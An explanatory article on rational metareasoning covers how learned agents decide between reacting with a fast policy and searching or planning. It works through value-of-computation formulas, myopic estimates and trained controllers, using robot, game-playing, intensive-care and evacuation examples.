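# Rational metareasoning: when should a learned agent stop reacting and start searching?

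## What is being decided when an agent chooses between reacting and searching?

Rational metareasoning is the study of how an agent with limited time and computing power should decide what to compute, and when to stop computing and act. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since about 1990. It matters in practice because many current systems can either act immediately on a trained neural network's output or first work out where several possible actions would lead. The slower method often gives a better action, but it uses time and hardware, and the world may change in the meantime. Rational metareasoning treats the choice to compute as a decision in its own right. A computation is worth doing when the expected improvement in the action is large enough to justify the delay and the hardware use.

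### A robot at a blocked corridor

A robot has delivered parcels along the same office corridors for months. Most of the obstacles it meets are cardboard boxes, which it nudges aside. One day it finds a stepladder across the corridor with an electrician at the top. The robot can nudge the ladder as it would a box, squeeze through the gap beside it, wait, or take a longer route.

Researchers usually describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process, and Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, use the standard definition. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment: where the robot, the ladder and the electrician are, and which parcels are on board. An action *a* is something the robot can do next, and a transition rule gives the probability of each state that might follow. The reward *r*(*s*, *a*) is a number that scores each step. The designers choose it; here it might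 be −1 for every second on the road and +100 for a delivered parcel. A policy π is a rule for picking actions, and the agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

which is the sum of all future rewards, averaged over chance, with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The example reward does not mention the electrician. If the designers want an injury to count, they have to put it there.

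A *fast policy* is a trained network that maps a situation to an action without lookahead. The robot's policy turns a camera image into wheel speeds. *Search*, also called planning, is computation before acting that compares possible courses of action using a model of their consequences. This *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The robot can use it to simulate the nudge and the detour, predict that the nudge would tip the ladder, and score both options. The *controller* is the part of the agent, separate or built in, that decides whether to act now or search first. To *escalate* is to hand a decision from the fast policy to search.

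In agents built on large language models, the role of search is played by *explicit reasoning*, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. The match is loose, since a model can write a page about the ladder without comparing the nudge with the detour.

### Copying the search

The fast policy can learn from the search. In *distillation*, search produces good actions in many situations, and the policy network trains on them until it can reproduce them without searching. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, did this for the board game Hex. Their search simulated 10,000 games before each move, while the network chose a move immediately. After training on about 400,000 of the search's moves, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. They then used the network to steer the search towards promising moves,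 and used the stronger search to produce better training examples for the network.

That experiment also bears on safety, because it shows that the error rate of a network trained to copy a search is a poor guide to its play unless one knows where the errors fall. One network trained only on the moves the search chose, and it failed to predict the choice 47.0% of the time. A second network trained on the share of simulations the search had spent on each move, with the loss −Σₐ [n(s,a)/n(s)] log π(a|s), where n(s,a) counts the simulations through move *a* and n(s) counts them all. It failed slightly more often, 47.7% of the time, but played about 50 Elo points better (Elo is the rating scale used in chess). This loss penalizes the network less for confusing two moves of nearly equal strength, so training concentrates its accuracy on positions where a wrong move does more harm.

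A copy is also only as good as the range of situations it was trained on. The robot's search may have solved thousands of corridors with boxes in them and none with a ladder. When a ladder appears, the fast policy will still output an action, quite possibly the nudge.

Errors then compound, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains. Suppose an agent copying a teacher errs with probability ε per step in the states the teacher visits, and a task lasts T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. One error can carry the agent into states the teacher never entered, and it may keep erring there until the task ends. The agent has T chances to make that first error and up to T steps of loss afterwards, so its loss beyond the teacher's can reach T²ε. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 100, which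 is equivalent to failing at every step.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The copy acts, the teacher gives the right action for each state the copy reaches, and the copy retrains on all the data collected so far. One of their tests used DAgger to copy a near-optimal planner playing *Super Mario Bros.* The extra cost now grows only as uTε, plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If a robot's mistake is to bump a box, u is small, but if it topples a ladder, u can be as large as the cost of the whole task, and the guarantee is then no better than the old one.

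Imitation can fail more severely when actions vary continuously, as wheel speeds and steering angles do. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that on some problems, any smooth, deterministic copy of the teacher makes larger errors in use than on the teacher's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even when the physical system damps small disturbances by itself. The result describes the worst case, and the problem can sometimes be avoided. Ordinary copying is safe if the teacher's demonstrations are spread widely enough, and policies that commit to several actions at a time did much better in the paper's simulations. But when the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule the problem out.

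### Always react, always search, or choose each time

A designer with both a fast policy and a search can use the search only during training and have the robot always react afterward. The robot then acts quickly and with little computation, but when it meets the ladder, it has only the fast copy and cannot search.

A robot that always searches spends time planning every decision, even routine ones such as continuing down an empty corridor. The planning time depends heavily on the world model. In robot-arm experiments in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), planning each action took 16 seconds with a world model that predicts compact representations of the scene and 4 minutes with one that generates video. At 4 minutes per action, picking up one object and putting it down takes over an hour. In *Cosmos Policy* (2026), the ALOHA robot pauses for 0.95 seconds to produce two seconds of movement when it acts directly,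 and for 4.9 seconds, using eight high-end processors, when it searches among eight candidate movements. Search is getting faster. *Fast-JEPA* (November 2026) uses the world model to build a first plan and starts the search from there, which cuts the delay substantially while keeping success rates competitive. Its benchmark includes tests in which planning and moving share a single time limit, so a good plan can still fail if it takes too long to compute.

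More search can make behaviour worse. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) prompted language-model agents to plan at different intervals during long tasks. The agents did best at an intermediate interval, and worse when they planned before every action or never planned. The researchers count instability among the drawbacks of planning, along with computation and delay, because an agent that keeps changing its plan may backtrack or switch back and forth between goals.

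The third option is to choose between reacting and searching at each step. Labiosa and Hanna compared all three options on five tasks, with the return defined as the negative of the time spent planning and acting. In Box Push, a puzzle in which a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be retrieved, always reacting averaged −133.0. Always searching averaged −44.7 at the best of three fixed depths, but −306.1 at the shallowest, which was worse than not searching at all. A controller trained to choose at each step averaged −24.3. In a navigation task, choosing was only slightly better than the best fixed search, averaging −39.6 against −41.2. The conditions favored search, because the agent had a perfect world model and its environment didn't change while it planned.

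Letting an agent choose between reacting and searching adds a new way to fail. The controller has to judge whether search would help before any search has happened, so it can choose to react in a position that needs search, such as a ladder in Go.

### Critical, difficult and unfamiliar states

The ladder is dangerous, new to the robot and perhaps awkward to get round. These are three different properties that are easy to confuse. A state is *safety-critical* if some available action leads to serious or irreversible harm. It is *difficult* if finding a good action takes a lot of skill or computation, and *unfamiliar* if it differs from the situations the fast policy was trained on.

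A controller that searches only when a problem is difficult or unfamiliar can search when little is at stake and react when a mistake would be dangerous. For example, a delivery robot passes the open top of a staircase every morning. The controller reacts there because the staircase is familiar and the right action, driving on, is easy to choose, but a sharp left turn would send the robot down onto anyone climbing up. The controller searches for the shortest route for thirty deliveries because the problem is difficult, although a poor answer only makes some parcels late. It also searches when it meets a new orange carpet, which may look like nothing in the training data and still be harmless.

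Reacting at the stairs may well be right if the fast policy never turns left there. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) raises the same issue with a car alone on a straight road. The state looks uncritical, but jerking the wheel would send the car into a wall. Taken literally, the definition of criticality would make almost every moment of driving critical, so the paper suggests giving more weight to the actions an agent is likely to take. This weighting makes criticality more useful for deciding when to search, but it requires a good estimate of what the fast policy will do.

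Car-safety engineers already distinguish danger from unfamiliarity. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard ISO 21448 classes driving scenarios as known or unknown and, separately, as hazardous or not. The standard aims to reduce the set of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous.

Machine-learning researchers have tried to compute criticality from the agent's own estimates. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical when acting at random would be much worse than acting well:

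maxₐ Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s,a) > t.

Here Q(s,a) is the return the agent expects after taking action *a* in state *s*, |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold. On an empty highway the gap is small, because driving slightly faster or slower makes little difference. When the car in front brakes hard, the gap is large. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) measure something similar by replaying a moment with several random actions in place of the agent's own and recording the average drop in return. From this they derive a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before the loss passes a set limit. In the Atari game *Beamrider*, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. If losses are this concentrated in other environments, a controller could search rarely and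 still cover much of the danger.

These measures only approximate safety-criticality and can fail to detect it. They are calculated from reward, so they include a lost point in a video game but omit an injury to an electrician unless the designers wrote injuries into the reward. Averaging over actions can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose the robot has 100 possible moves, of which 99 are worth 10 and one is worth −90. The average is 9, so the formula gives a gap of only 1, although the bad move is worth 100 less than any other. The estimates may also be wrong. Huang and colleagues describe a car that has not learned that stopping at a red light matters, and so does not identify the light as critical. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) points out a problem with timing. Once a collision is imminent, every action may score about equally badly, so the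 gap closes when it is already too late for search to be useful.

### Where the designers' objective enters

In some designs, the choice between reacting and searching also determines whether the agent checks an action against its objective at all. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gives a clear example in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He describes an agent with two modes, modelled on Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2". In Mode-1, a perception module encodes the situation as s[0] and a policy module returns an action, a[0] = A(s[0]). In Mode-2, an actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores each predicted state. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total cost, then the agent carries out the first action or first few and repeats the process.

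The cost has two parts, a trainable critic that predicts future costs and a hard-wired *intrinsic cost*. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples of what the intrinsic cost would cover. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be closed to learning and outside modification so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour.

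But Mode-1 uses neither the world model nor the cost to pick an action, so the hard-wired objective screens actions only when the agent searches. Suppose the intrinsic cost penalises any contact with an occupied ladder. In Mode-2 the robot would predict a high cost for nudging the ladder and choose another action, while in Mode-1 it would nudge the ladder. The cost module still scores the states the agent passes through and stores the results for later learning, but that is too late to protect the electrician on the ladder.

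LeCun's design partly addresses this through distillation. Because Mode-2 is "onerous", the agent trains its policy module to reproduce the actions that Mode-2 chose, which already reflect the cost. Mode-1 therefore follows the objective only indirectly and only where the copy is accurate, and it can fail at the first ladder. If the designers later revise the objective, search applies the new one immediately, while the fast policy follows the old one until someone retrains it.

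In LeCun's architecture, a module called the configurator chooses between the modes, and Meta AI listed how to build and train it among the open problems. Which decisions it assigns to Mode-2 matters more than how many. A robot that searches at 95% of its decisions but reacts at the ladder has bypassed its objective at the one point where it was needed. In three of Labiosa and Hanna's tasks, the controller ended up reacting every time after they kept training the fast policy on the search's choices. That was the right result for them, because the only aim was to reach the goal quickly and the fast policy had become good at it. In an agent built on LeCun's plan, the same shift would mean that the robot never checked an action against the hard-wired cost before taking it.

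## How much is a computation worth?

A controller that chooses between reacting and searching has to estimate what a search is worth before running it. The basic idea comes from the economics of information. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out that a decision maker should pay no more for a piece of information than the improvement they expect it to bring to the decision. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), James Matheson applied Howard's reasoning to computations in 1968, and in the same year the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Good called the ideal Type II rationality, in which an agent follows decision theory and also takes into account the time and effort of reasoning. An agent with Type I rationality only has to reach conclusions that obey decision theory, however long that takes.

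In the late 1980s Eric Horvitz, and separately Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, turned this into a theory that programs could use. Russell and Wefald explained theirs at length in their 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*.

### The definition and its main consequence

Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarizes the definitions in the book. At every moment the agent has a current best action, α, which it would take if it had to act now. For an agent with a fast policy, α is the action that the network proposes. After a computation S the best action may be a different one, α_S. The *value of computation* is

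V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(|S|),

where U is the utility of taking an action, |S| is the time the computation takes and TC is the cost of that time. The first two terms are the benefit of the computation, and the third is its price.

The agent does not know the true utilities, or it would have no need to compute. It has estimates. Write μ(a) for its present estimate of action *a*, and μ′(a) for the estimate it will have after the computation, which it cannot know in advance. The expected value is then

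E[V(S)] = E[maxₐ μ′(a)] − μ(α) − TC(|S|).

The theory's main consequence is that a computation has no expected benefit if it cannot change the agent's action, though it still takes time. If the agent's estimates are unbiased, it cannot expect a computation to push any of them in a particular direction, because it would already have made the correction. So E[μ′(a)] = μ(a) for every action, including α. The largest new estimate is never smaller than the new estimate of α, so the expected benefit is never negative. If α still has the highest estimate whatever the computation returns, the largest new estimate is always μ′(α), which averages μ(α), so the expected benefit is exactly zero.

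This holds even if the agent would learn a lot from the computation. A robot that has settled on the long way round could work out whether a nudge would tip the ladder or only scratch it, but it will take the long way in either case. However, the formula counts only the current decision. If the agent later trains its fast policy on what the search found, a search that doesn't change the current action may still improve later reactions.

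Suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is worth 14 with probability 0.2 and 6.5 otherwise. B averages 8, so an agent that acts now takes A. A search would reveal B's actual value. With probability 0.2 the agent would then switch to B and gain 4, and otherwise it would stay with A and gain nothing, so the expected benefit of searching is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If searching reduces the payoff by 0.5, the agent should search, for an expected net gain of 0.3, even though the search leaves its choice unchanged four times out of five. If searching reduces the payoff by 1, the agent should act without searching.

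Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, writes the benefit of examining a rival to the current best action as

E[Δ] = ∫ p(x) (x − μ(α)) dx, taken over x > μ(α),

where p(x) is the probability density of the rival's estimate after the computation. Only the part of the distribution above the current best counts. If B's bad outcome were −100 instead of 6.5, finding out about B would still be worth 0.8, because the agent was not going to take B anyway.

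When an agent examines the action it is about to take, the search is valuable only if it could reveal an outcome bad enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose the delivery robot's reward does count injuries, so that it values a nudge at 95 if the obstacle slides aside and at −900 if it topples onto someone, and values the detour at 80. If the robot puts the chance of toppling at 1%, the nudge averages about 85 and is the current best action. A search that would show whether the obstacle will topple is worth 0.01 × (80 + 900) = 9.8, which justifies a fairly long pause. If the robot puts the chance at 0.01%, the same search in the same corridor is worth only about 0.1, so if searching reduces the reward by 0.5, the robot will nudge without searching. The calculation uses the robot's own probabilities, so a robot that is wrongly confident that the obstacle won't topple will also undervalue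 the search that could correct it.

A game-playing program can skip most of the tree of possible continuations because computations that can't affect its choice of move are worth nothing. Russell calls a position irrelevant if no change in its value could alter which move looks best. His Othello program kept running the computation with the highest expected net value until none was positive, and then moved. It won six of eight games against a standard alpha-beta search looking six moves deep, while examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. We can't conclude much about playing strength from eight games. The reduction in positions is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't account for the time the program spent deciding what to examine.

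### Stopping a calculation in intensive care

Thinking in a board game uses only clock time, but in some settings the delay itself does harm. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) works through such a case. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing, and a computer assistant has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure. If she is put on a ventilator she doesn't need, she faces a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying of something like pneumonia. If she needs it and doesn't get it, she may go into cardiac arrest.

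The recommendation depends on p, the probability that she is in respiratory failure. Let L₁ be the loss from ventilating her needlessly and L₂ the loss from failing to ventilate her when she needs it. The two options are equally good when p equals

p* = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂),

and above that threshold the assistant should recommend the ventilator. If the second mistake is nine times as bad as the first, p* is 0.1.

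Computing p exactly from a network of 37 linked medical variables is slow, so the program computes an upper and a lower bound and narrows the gap between them. In a typical case the gap halved every 36 seconds on the hardware of the time, reaching about 0.25 after 72 seconds. Suppose the bounds are then 0.30 and 0.55 and the threshold is 0.1. Every value left in the range is above the threshold, so more computation wouldn't change the program's advice and it should stop. Horvitz and colleagues found that in sample cases both bounds could fall on the same side of the threshold well before the calculation was complete. They also modeled the benefit of ventilating a patient in respiratory failure as shrinking with every moment of delay, so longer computation worsens the patient's prospects.

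### Computing as a sequence of moves

Search consists of many small computations, and the result of one affects whether the next is worth running. Hay and colleagues therefore treat the whole process as a Markov decision process of its own, the *metalevel decision process*. Its state is the list of results the agent has computed so far, s = ⟨e₁, …, eₙ⟩. Its moves are the available computations plus one special move, ⊥, which means "stop and act". Every computation brings a reward of −c. Stopping brings the estimated worth of the best action, given the results so far. A rule π for choosing among these moves therefore earns, on average,

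V^π(s) = E[ −cN + maxₐ μ(a | s_N) ],

where N is the number of computations the agent runs before it stops.

A limit on thinking time follows quickly. The best rule does at least as well as stopping at once, and no amount of computing can beat knowing the true utilities. Together these give

E[N] ≤ (1/c) × ( E[maxₐ U(a)] − maxₐ μ(a | s) ).

The expression in brackets is what Howard called the value of perfect information. In the example with actions A and B, it is 0.8, so if each computation reduces utility by 0.1, even the best controller averages at most eight computations.

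That limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues constructed a case in which the agent compares a sure thing with an option whose simulated successes and failures may keep cancelling out. Each time they cancel out, the agent is back where it began, so if the first simulation was worth running, another one is too. An optimal agent can therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth. A robot in traffic would also need a hard deadline, which designers can add by including elapsed time in the state.

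The same analysis showed that many programs that play Go by simulating games chose which move to simulate next with unsuitable methods. These methods were designed for slot machines, where every trial wins or loses real money, so they steer away from options that look bad. But a simulated move takes about the same computing time whether it ends well or terribly, and a bad outcome in a simulation harms nobody. Slot-machine methods also have no rule for when to stop. Hay and colleagues' alternatives did better both on single decisions and in Go.

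### Why looking one computation ahead stops too early

Russell and Wefald seldom solved the full sequential problem. They used a *myopic estimate*, valuing each computation as if the agent had to act right after it. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they call this the single-step assumption and show that it is untenable in general. Even so, an Othello program built on it soundly beat alpha-beta search.

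A small change to the earlier example shows how it fails. A is worth 10 and the agent's estimate of B starts at 8. Two searches are available, and each moves the estimate up or down by 1.5 with equal probability. After one search, the estimate is 9.5 or 6.5. Both are below 10, so the agent takes A either way and the search is worth 0. After two searches, the estimate is 11 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ½ and 5 with probability ¼. The agent switches to B in the first case and gains 1, so the two searches together are worth 0.25.

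A controller that looks ahead can do slightly better than one that always runs both searches. It runs the first search and acts immediately if B falls to 6.5, since a second search could raise B only to 8. If B rises to 9.5, it runs the second search. This takes 1.5 searches on average. Each search subtracts c from the gain, so the average net gain is 0.25 − 1.5c, or 0.10 when c = 0.1. A myopic controller never runs the first search for any positive c, so it never reaches the point where the second would look worthwhile.

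Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic estimate favors computing, the optimal controller also computes, but the myopic controller may stop where the optimal one would continue. An agent that relies on the myopic estimate is therefore biased toward reacting.

Ordinary route planning often has the same structure. Prasangsit (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, a summary of the book's chapter on search, describes a planner that rates each first step by the best continuation it has found so far. To lower a step's rating, the planner must discover that every continuation that looks this good is worse than it seems. If there are two, finding that one is worse leaves the rating unchanged, so the myopic estimate of the value of examining either is zero.

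In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm give an example in which the wrong action destroys the agent. A robot reaches a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0. Climbing down anything but a staircase, or jumping anything but a hole, wrecks the robot, so it must be certain before it tries either. It can check whether it is inside a building, in which case the gap is a staircase. It can also drop an object into the gap and listen, or see whether it can walk round the gap.

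With time for one test, the robot should check for a building, which yields ⅓ on average. Dropping an object is worth nothing by itself, because no result identifies the gap for certain. With time for two tests, the best plan is to drop the object first and use what the robot hears to choose the second test, which yields 5/12 on average. A myopic robot would rule out dropping the object because it values each test by itself.

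### What the theory assumes

Russell and Wefald's formula subtracts a time cost that depends only on how long the computation takes. This assumes that a delay lowers the value of every action by the same amount, and that the world doesn't change in the meantime. These assumptions nearly hold for a chess clock, but not for a robot in front of a ladder, because the electrician may climb down while the robot is thinking, which would change the values of the nudge and the detour.

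The derivation also needs unbiased estimates and, more demandingly, an agent that knows how likely each possible result of a computation is before running it. In the examples above, those probabilities were given. For Othello, Russell obtained them from statistics on how much a position's value tends to change when it is examined further. A robot would need similar records of its own searches in situations like its current one.

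### Reasoning about reasoning

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation that takes time. An agent could also work out whether that time is well spent, then whether this second computation is worthwhile, and so on without end. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, argues that an agent with a good planner will often do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, since it uses more computation to reach the same action. Some metareasoning can still do better than either. Sezener compares this with training a neural network, where many quick, imprecise updates usually work better than a few slow, exact ones.

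Conitzer and Sandholm showed that three basic versions of the exact problem are computationally hard. Dividing a fixed amount of thinking time among several tasks is NP-complete, even when the agent knows precisely how much each task would benefit. This puts it in the same class as packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit, where the known exact methods can become very slow as the number of items grows. Choosing which of several actions to evaluate next is at least as hard, even if evaluating any one of them takes a single trivial step. Choosing tests to find out what situation the agent is in, as at the gap in the floor, is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe to be harder still.

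*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) proves a more encouraging theorem. For planning in a Markov decision process, optimal metareasoning takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to completion. The two results are compatible because this one measures difficulty against a full run of the planner, which may already take an enormous amount of time. The paper also explains why the theorem is of little practical use. The extra time is too large to ignore, so the agent would have to decide whether metareasoning is itself worthwhile, and the regress starts again. Writing down the metareasoning problem may require running the planner to completion, by which time the agent already has the plan. The agent would also have to know in advance how the planner will behave at each step.

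In practice, designers end the regress by giving the agent a rule for deciding when to compute that takes little computation to apply, and not letting the agent deliberate about the rule. Horvitz and colleagues suggested working out such rules offline, when time is plentiful, and storing them.

### Learning a mixture of bounds

In 2018, Callaway, Gul and colleagues, in *Learning to select computations*, found a way to correct the myopic estimate without solving the whole problem. As long as more computing never makes decisions worse on average, the benefit of starting to compute lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. It is at least the myopic benefit, which they write VOI₁, and at most the value of perfect information, VPI. Their controller interpolates between the two:

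VOC(c, b) ≈ w₁·VOI₁(c, b) + w₂·VPI(b) + w₃·VPI_sub(c, b) − w₄·cost(c).

Here *c* is a computation and *b* is the agent's current beliefs. VPI_sub is the value of perfect information about only the facts relevant to *c*. The first three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, so it can also account for the cost of further computations. The agent finds good weights by trial and error on practice problems before it makes any real decisions.

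In the example with two searches, B starts at 8 and each search carries a penalty of 0.1. Before the first search, VOI₁ is 0 and VPI is 0.25. With w₃ at 0 and w₄ at 1, any w₂ above 0.4 makes the estimate positive, so the controller searches. If B falls to 6.5, both measures are 0 and it stops. If B rises to 9.5, both are 0.5 and it searches again. This behavior is optimal, and it required choosing only one weight well.

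Callaway and colleagues tested the method on problems small enough to solve exactly. When the agent had to choose among two to five options after simulating them, the learned controller scored 0.654 out of a possible 0.660, or 99.1% of the optimum. The myopic rule scored 0.60, and simulating as much as possible scored 0.20. In small tree-shaped planning problems, the learned controller reached 98.4% of the optimum. Across trees of all sizes, it earned 0.392 per action and the myopic rule earned 0.307, while an agent that always planned everything lost 1.740.

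The gap between the learned and the myopic controllers depended on the penalty for each computation. In a simpler task, where the agent only had to decide when to stop gathering evidence, the researchers fitted the mixture to the exact value of computation. The best fit put most of its weight on VPI when the penalty was very small, and all of it on VOI₁ when the penalty was 0.1. This makes sense, because an agent that can justify only one computation loses nothing by ignoring the second. Myopia hurts performance when the penalty is small enough for many computations to be worthwhile.

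In their most realistic test, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit, so she should evacuate a city whenever its chance of severe damage exceeds 5%. She starts out believing that the chance is 10% for each city, so without simulations she would evacuate every city, but she gives that initial belief only the weight of a single observation.

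These figures happen to create the same problem as the two searches. One simulation in which the city escapes lowers the chance from 10% to 5%, where staying and leaving are equally good, so it saves nothing. A second such simulation lowers it to about 3.3%, and the expected loss from staying is then 0.67 instead of 1. The city escapes in both simulations with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the pair is worth about 0.29 per city, while the first alone is worth 0. A manager who trusted the myopic estimate would run no simulations and evacuate everyone.

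Her mistake would be wasteful but safe, because her default is the cautious option. An agent with a fast policy has no such guarantee. When it stops searching too early, it carries out whatever action the network proposed, and how dangerous that is depends on the action.

In simulated versions of the tornado problem with 10 or 30 cities, the learned controller led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly, which is a weak baseline. The controller took 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose each simulation, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours to run. The method is useful in cases like this, where running a computation takes far longer than deciding whether to run it.

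The approach has limits that matter for robots. The time needed to calculate VPI exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknown facts, and the agent needs an exact model of how its own computations behave. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, add that the method does not scale beyond small problems of the kind its inventors tested. The method also assumes that the world does not change while the agent computes.

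### Planning while the world moves

Lin drops that last assumption. In this version thinking is one of the agent's actions in the world, with its own cost and its own consequences. A drone that pauses to plan drifts with the wind, and a Mars rover that plans too long may still be planning when the sandstorm arrives. The metalevel state is a pair (s, χ), where *s* is the situation outside and χ is the internal state of the planner. If Q is the expected total cost of reaching the goal, the value of thinking for one more step is

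VOC(s, χ) = Q(act now) − Q(think).

The second term averages over all the places where the agent might find itself after thinking.

Neither term is known exactly, so Lin approximates both. The main assumption is again the myopic one that the agent will do no more thinking after this step. The rest of the method relies on a planner that keeps an upper bound on the cost of each action and lowers the bounds as it works. Lin predicts that the next drop in each bound will be a fraction ρ of the previous drop, where ρ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and is the same for all actions.

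Suppose the bound for the left-hand route is 20 and fell by 6 in the last round of planning, while the bound for the right-hand route is 18 and fell by 1. The agent currently prefers the right. After another round the bounds will be 20 − 6ρ and 18 − ρ, so the left-hand route will have the lower bound if ρ exceeds 0.4. The average saving over all values of ρ is 0.9. If the agent stays where it is while it thinks, another round is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the right-hand route kept the lower bound for every ρ, the saving would be 0, as the general theory requires.

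Lin tested this in four simulated worlds, each a 100-by-100 grid with winds that push the agent. In the simplest world, the agent stayed put while thinking, and the method beat every fixed schedule of planning and acting, including the best one chosen with hindsight. In another, the penalty for thinking or acting was about ten times larger in the starting cell than elsewhere. The agent thought there once, as the method always requires in a new place, then moved away and did the rest of its planning where the penalty was smaller.

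The results were poor in the third world, where the wind carried the agent along while it was thinking, nearly always away from the goal. The best approach was to plan for one to three steps and then move. Lin's agent often did well, but in some runs it got stuck. The wind would push it into a cell it had never visited, where it had no record of how the bounds had changed, so it couldn't predict the next drop. The method's rule in that situation is to think, and while the agent thought, the wind pushed it into another unfamiliar cell. In the fourth world, Lin added a wind along the northern edge that blew toward the goal. This gave the agent a chance to recover, and it performed much better.

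The third world shows that "when in doubt, think" is a cautious rule only where standing still is safe. A self-driving car that stops in a fast lane to analyze an unfamiliar object is in much the same position as Lin's agent.

Lin tried to fix this by looking several rounds of thinking ahead, but the results were poor because each predicted drop depended on an earlier prediction and the errors accumulated.

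Budd and colleagues measured how much the remaining myopia hurts performance by comparing Lin's method with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from experience how thinking later can help. They calculated each agent's excess cost, the amount by which its total cost exceeds that of a perfect plan that required no computation. In a racing task where an obstacle might block the shorter route, Lin's method had 37% more excess cost than the trained controller. In a task where a robot crosses a radioactive area and absorbs radiation while it plans, Lin's method had 2.4 times as much. It accounts for the radiation where the robot is standing, but it cannot foresee that the robot could stop and think in a safer place a few steps ahead. In one illustrated run, the trained controller planned briefly at the start, moved to a spot with little radiation, did most of its planning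 there, and then planned only once more in an 80-step journey.

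## How can a controller be trained to choose between reacting and planning?

A formula for the value of a computation requires probabilities that a robot rarely has, such as how likely a search is to change its current choice. Reinforcement learning can train a controller without them. The agent reacts in some situations and plans in others, and it receives the task reward minus a penalty for any computation. Training then makes the choices that led to higher reward more frequent. The resulting controller is usually a small network that takes a few signals as input and outputs "act" or "search", so it runs very quickly.

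### Two early controllers

Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, trained such a controller on a spaceship puzzle. The ship can fire its thrusters once and must then drift to its mothership in exactly 11 time steps, while the gravity of up to five planets bends its path. One network proposes a thrust. The controller then either fires the thrusters or has a world model simulate the flight, in which case the network uses the result to propose a better thrust. The agent can run up to ten simulations. Training minimizes

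L = L_P + Σₙ τₙ,

where L_P measures how badly the ship misses its target and τₙ is the price of the n-th simulation.

With five planets, an agent that always fired its first proposal had an average L_P of 0.583. Repeated simulation with a perfect world model cut this to 0.068, and even a poor learned model cut it to 0.375. The trained controller ran more simulations on harder puzzles. Its total loss was typically 15% lower than with the best fixed number of simulations when the world model was perfect, and 11% lower when it was a good learned one. The controller did much worse when it also had to choose between a good and a poor world model, and only 9% of those versions beat the best fixed schedule. Hamrick and colleagues partly attribute this to a training bonus for varied choices, which led the controller to simulate when it should have fired.

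*Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) extends this design to sequences of actions with an agent called the Imagination-based Planner. Before each thrust, its controller can act, simulate an action from the ship's present position, or continue from a position it has already simulated, which lets it build a tree of possible futures. Agents that built trees did better than agents that could only look one step ahead. As the researchers raised the penalty for simulating, the agent simulated less and finally not at all, and its task loss grew. This is the right response to the objective, but it means that the choice of penalty also affects how often the ship misses its target.

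### A controller that chooses throughout a task

At the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, Labiosa and Hanna presented a controller that repeatedly chooses between a complete fast policy and a separate planner until the agent reaches its goal. Each time, it can take one action from the fast policy or call the planner for a short, medium or long plan, which in most of the tasks means 5, 10 or 15 steps. The agent carries out the whole plan without replanning before the controller chooses again.

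The reward counts only time. A reaction earns −1, and a plan of k steps earns

−αk − k, with α = 0.5.

A 15-step plan therefore takes 7.5 time units to compute and 15 to carry out. If the fast policy could also reach the goal in 15 steps, reacting would take 15 time units and planning would take 22.5, so a 15-step plan is worthwhile only if it saves more than 7.5 steps. Treating planning time as proportional to depth is a simplification, because the computation a search needs can grow much faster.

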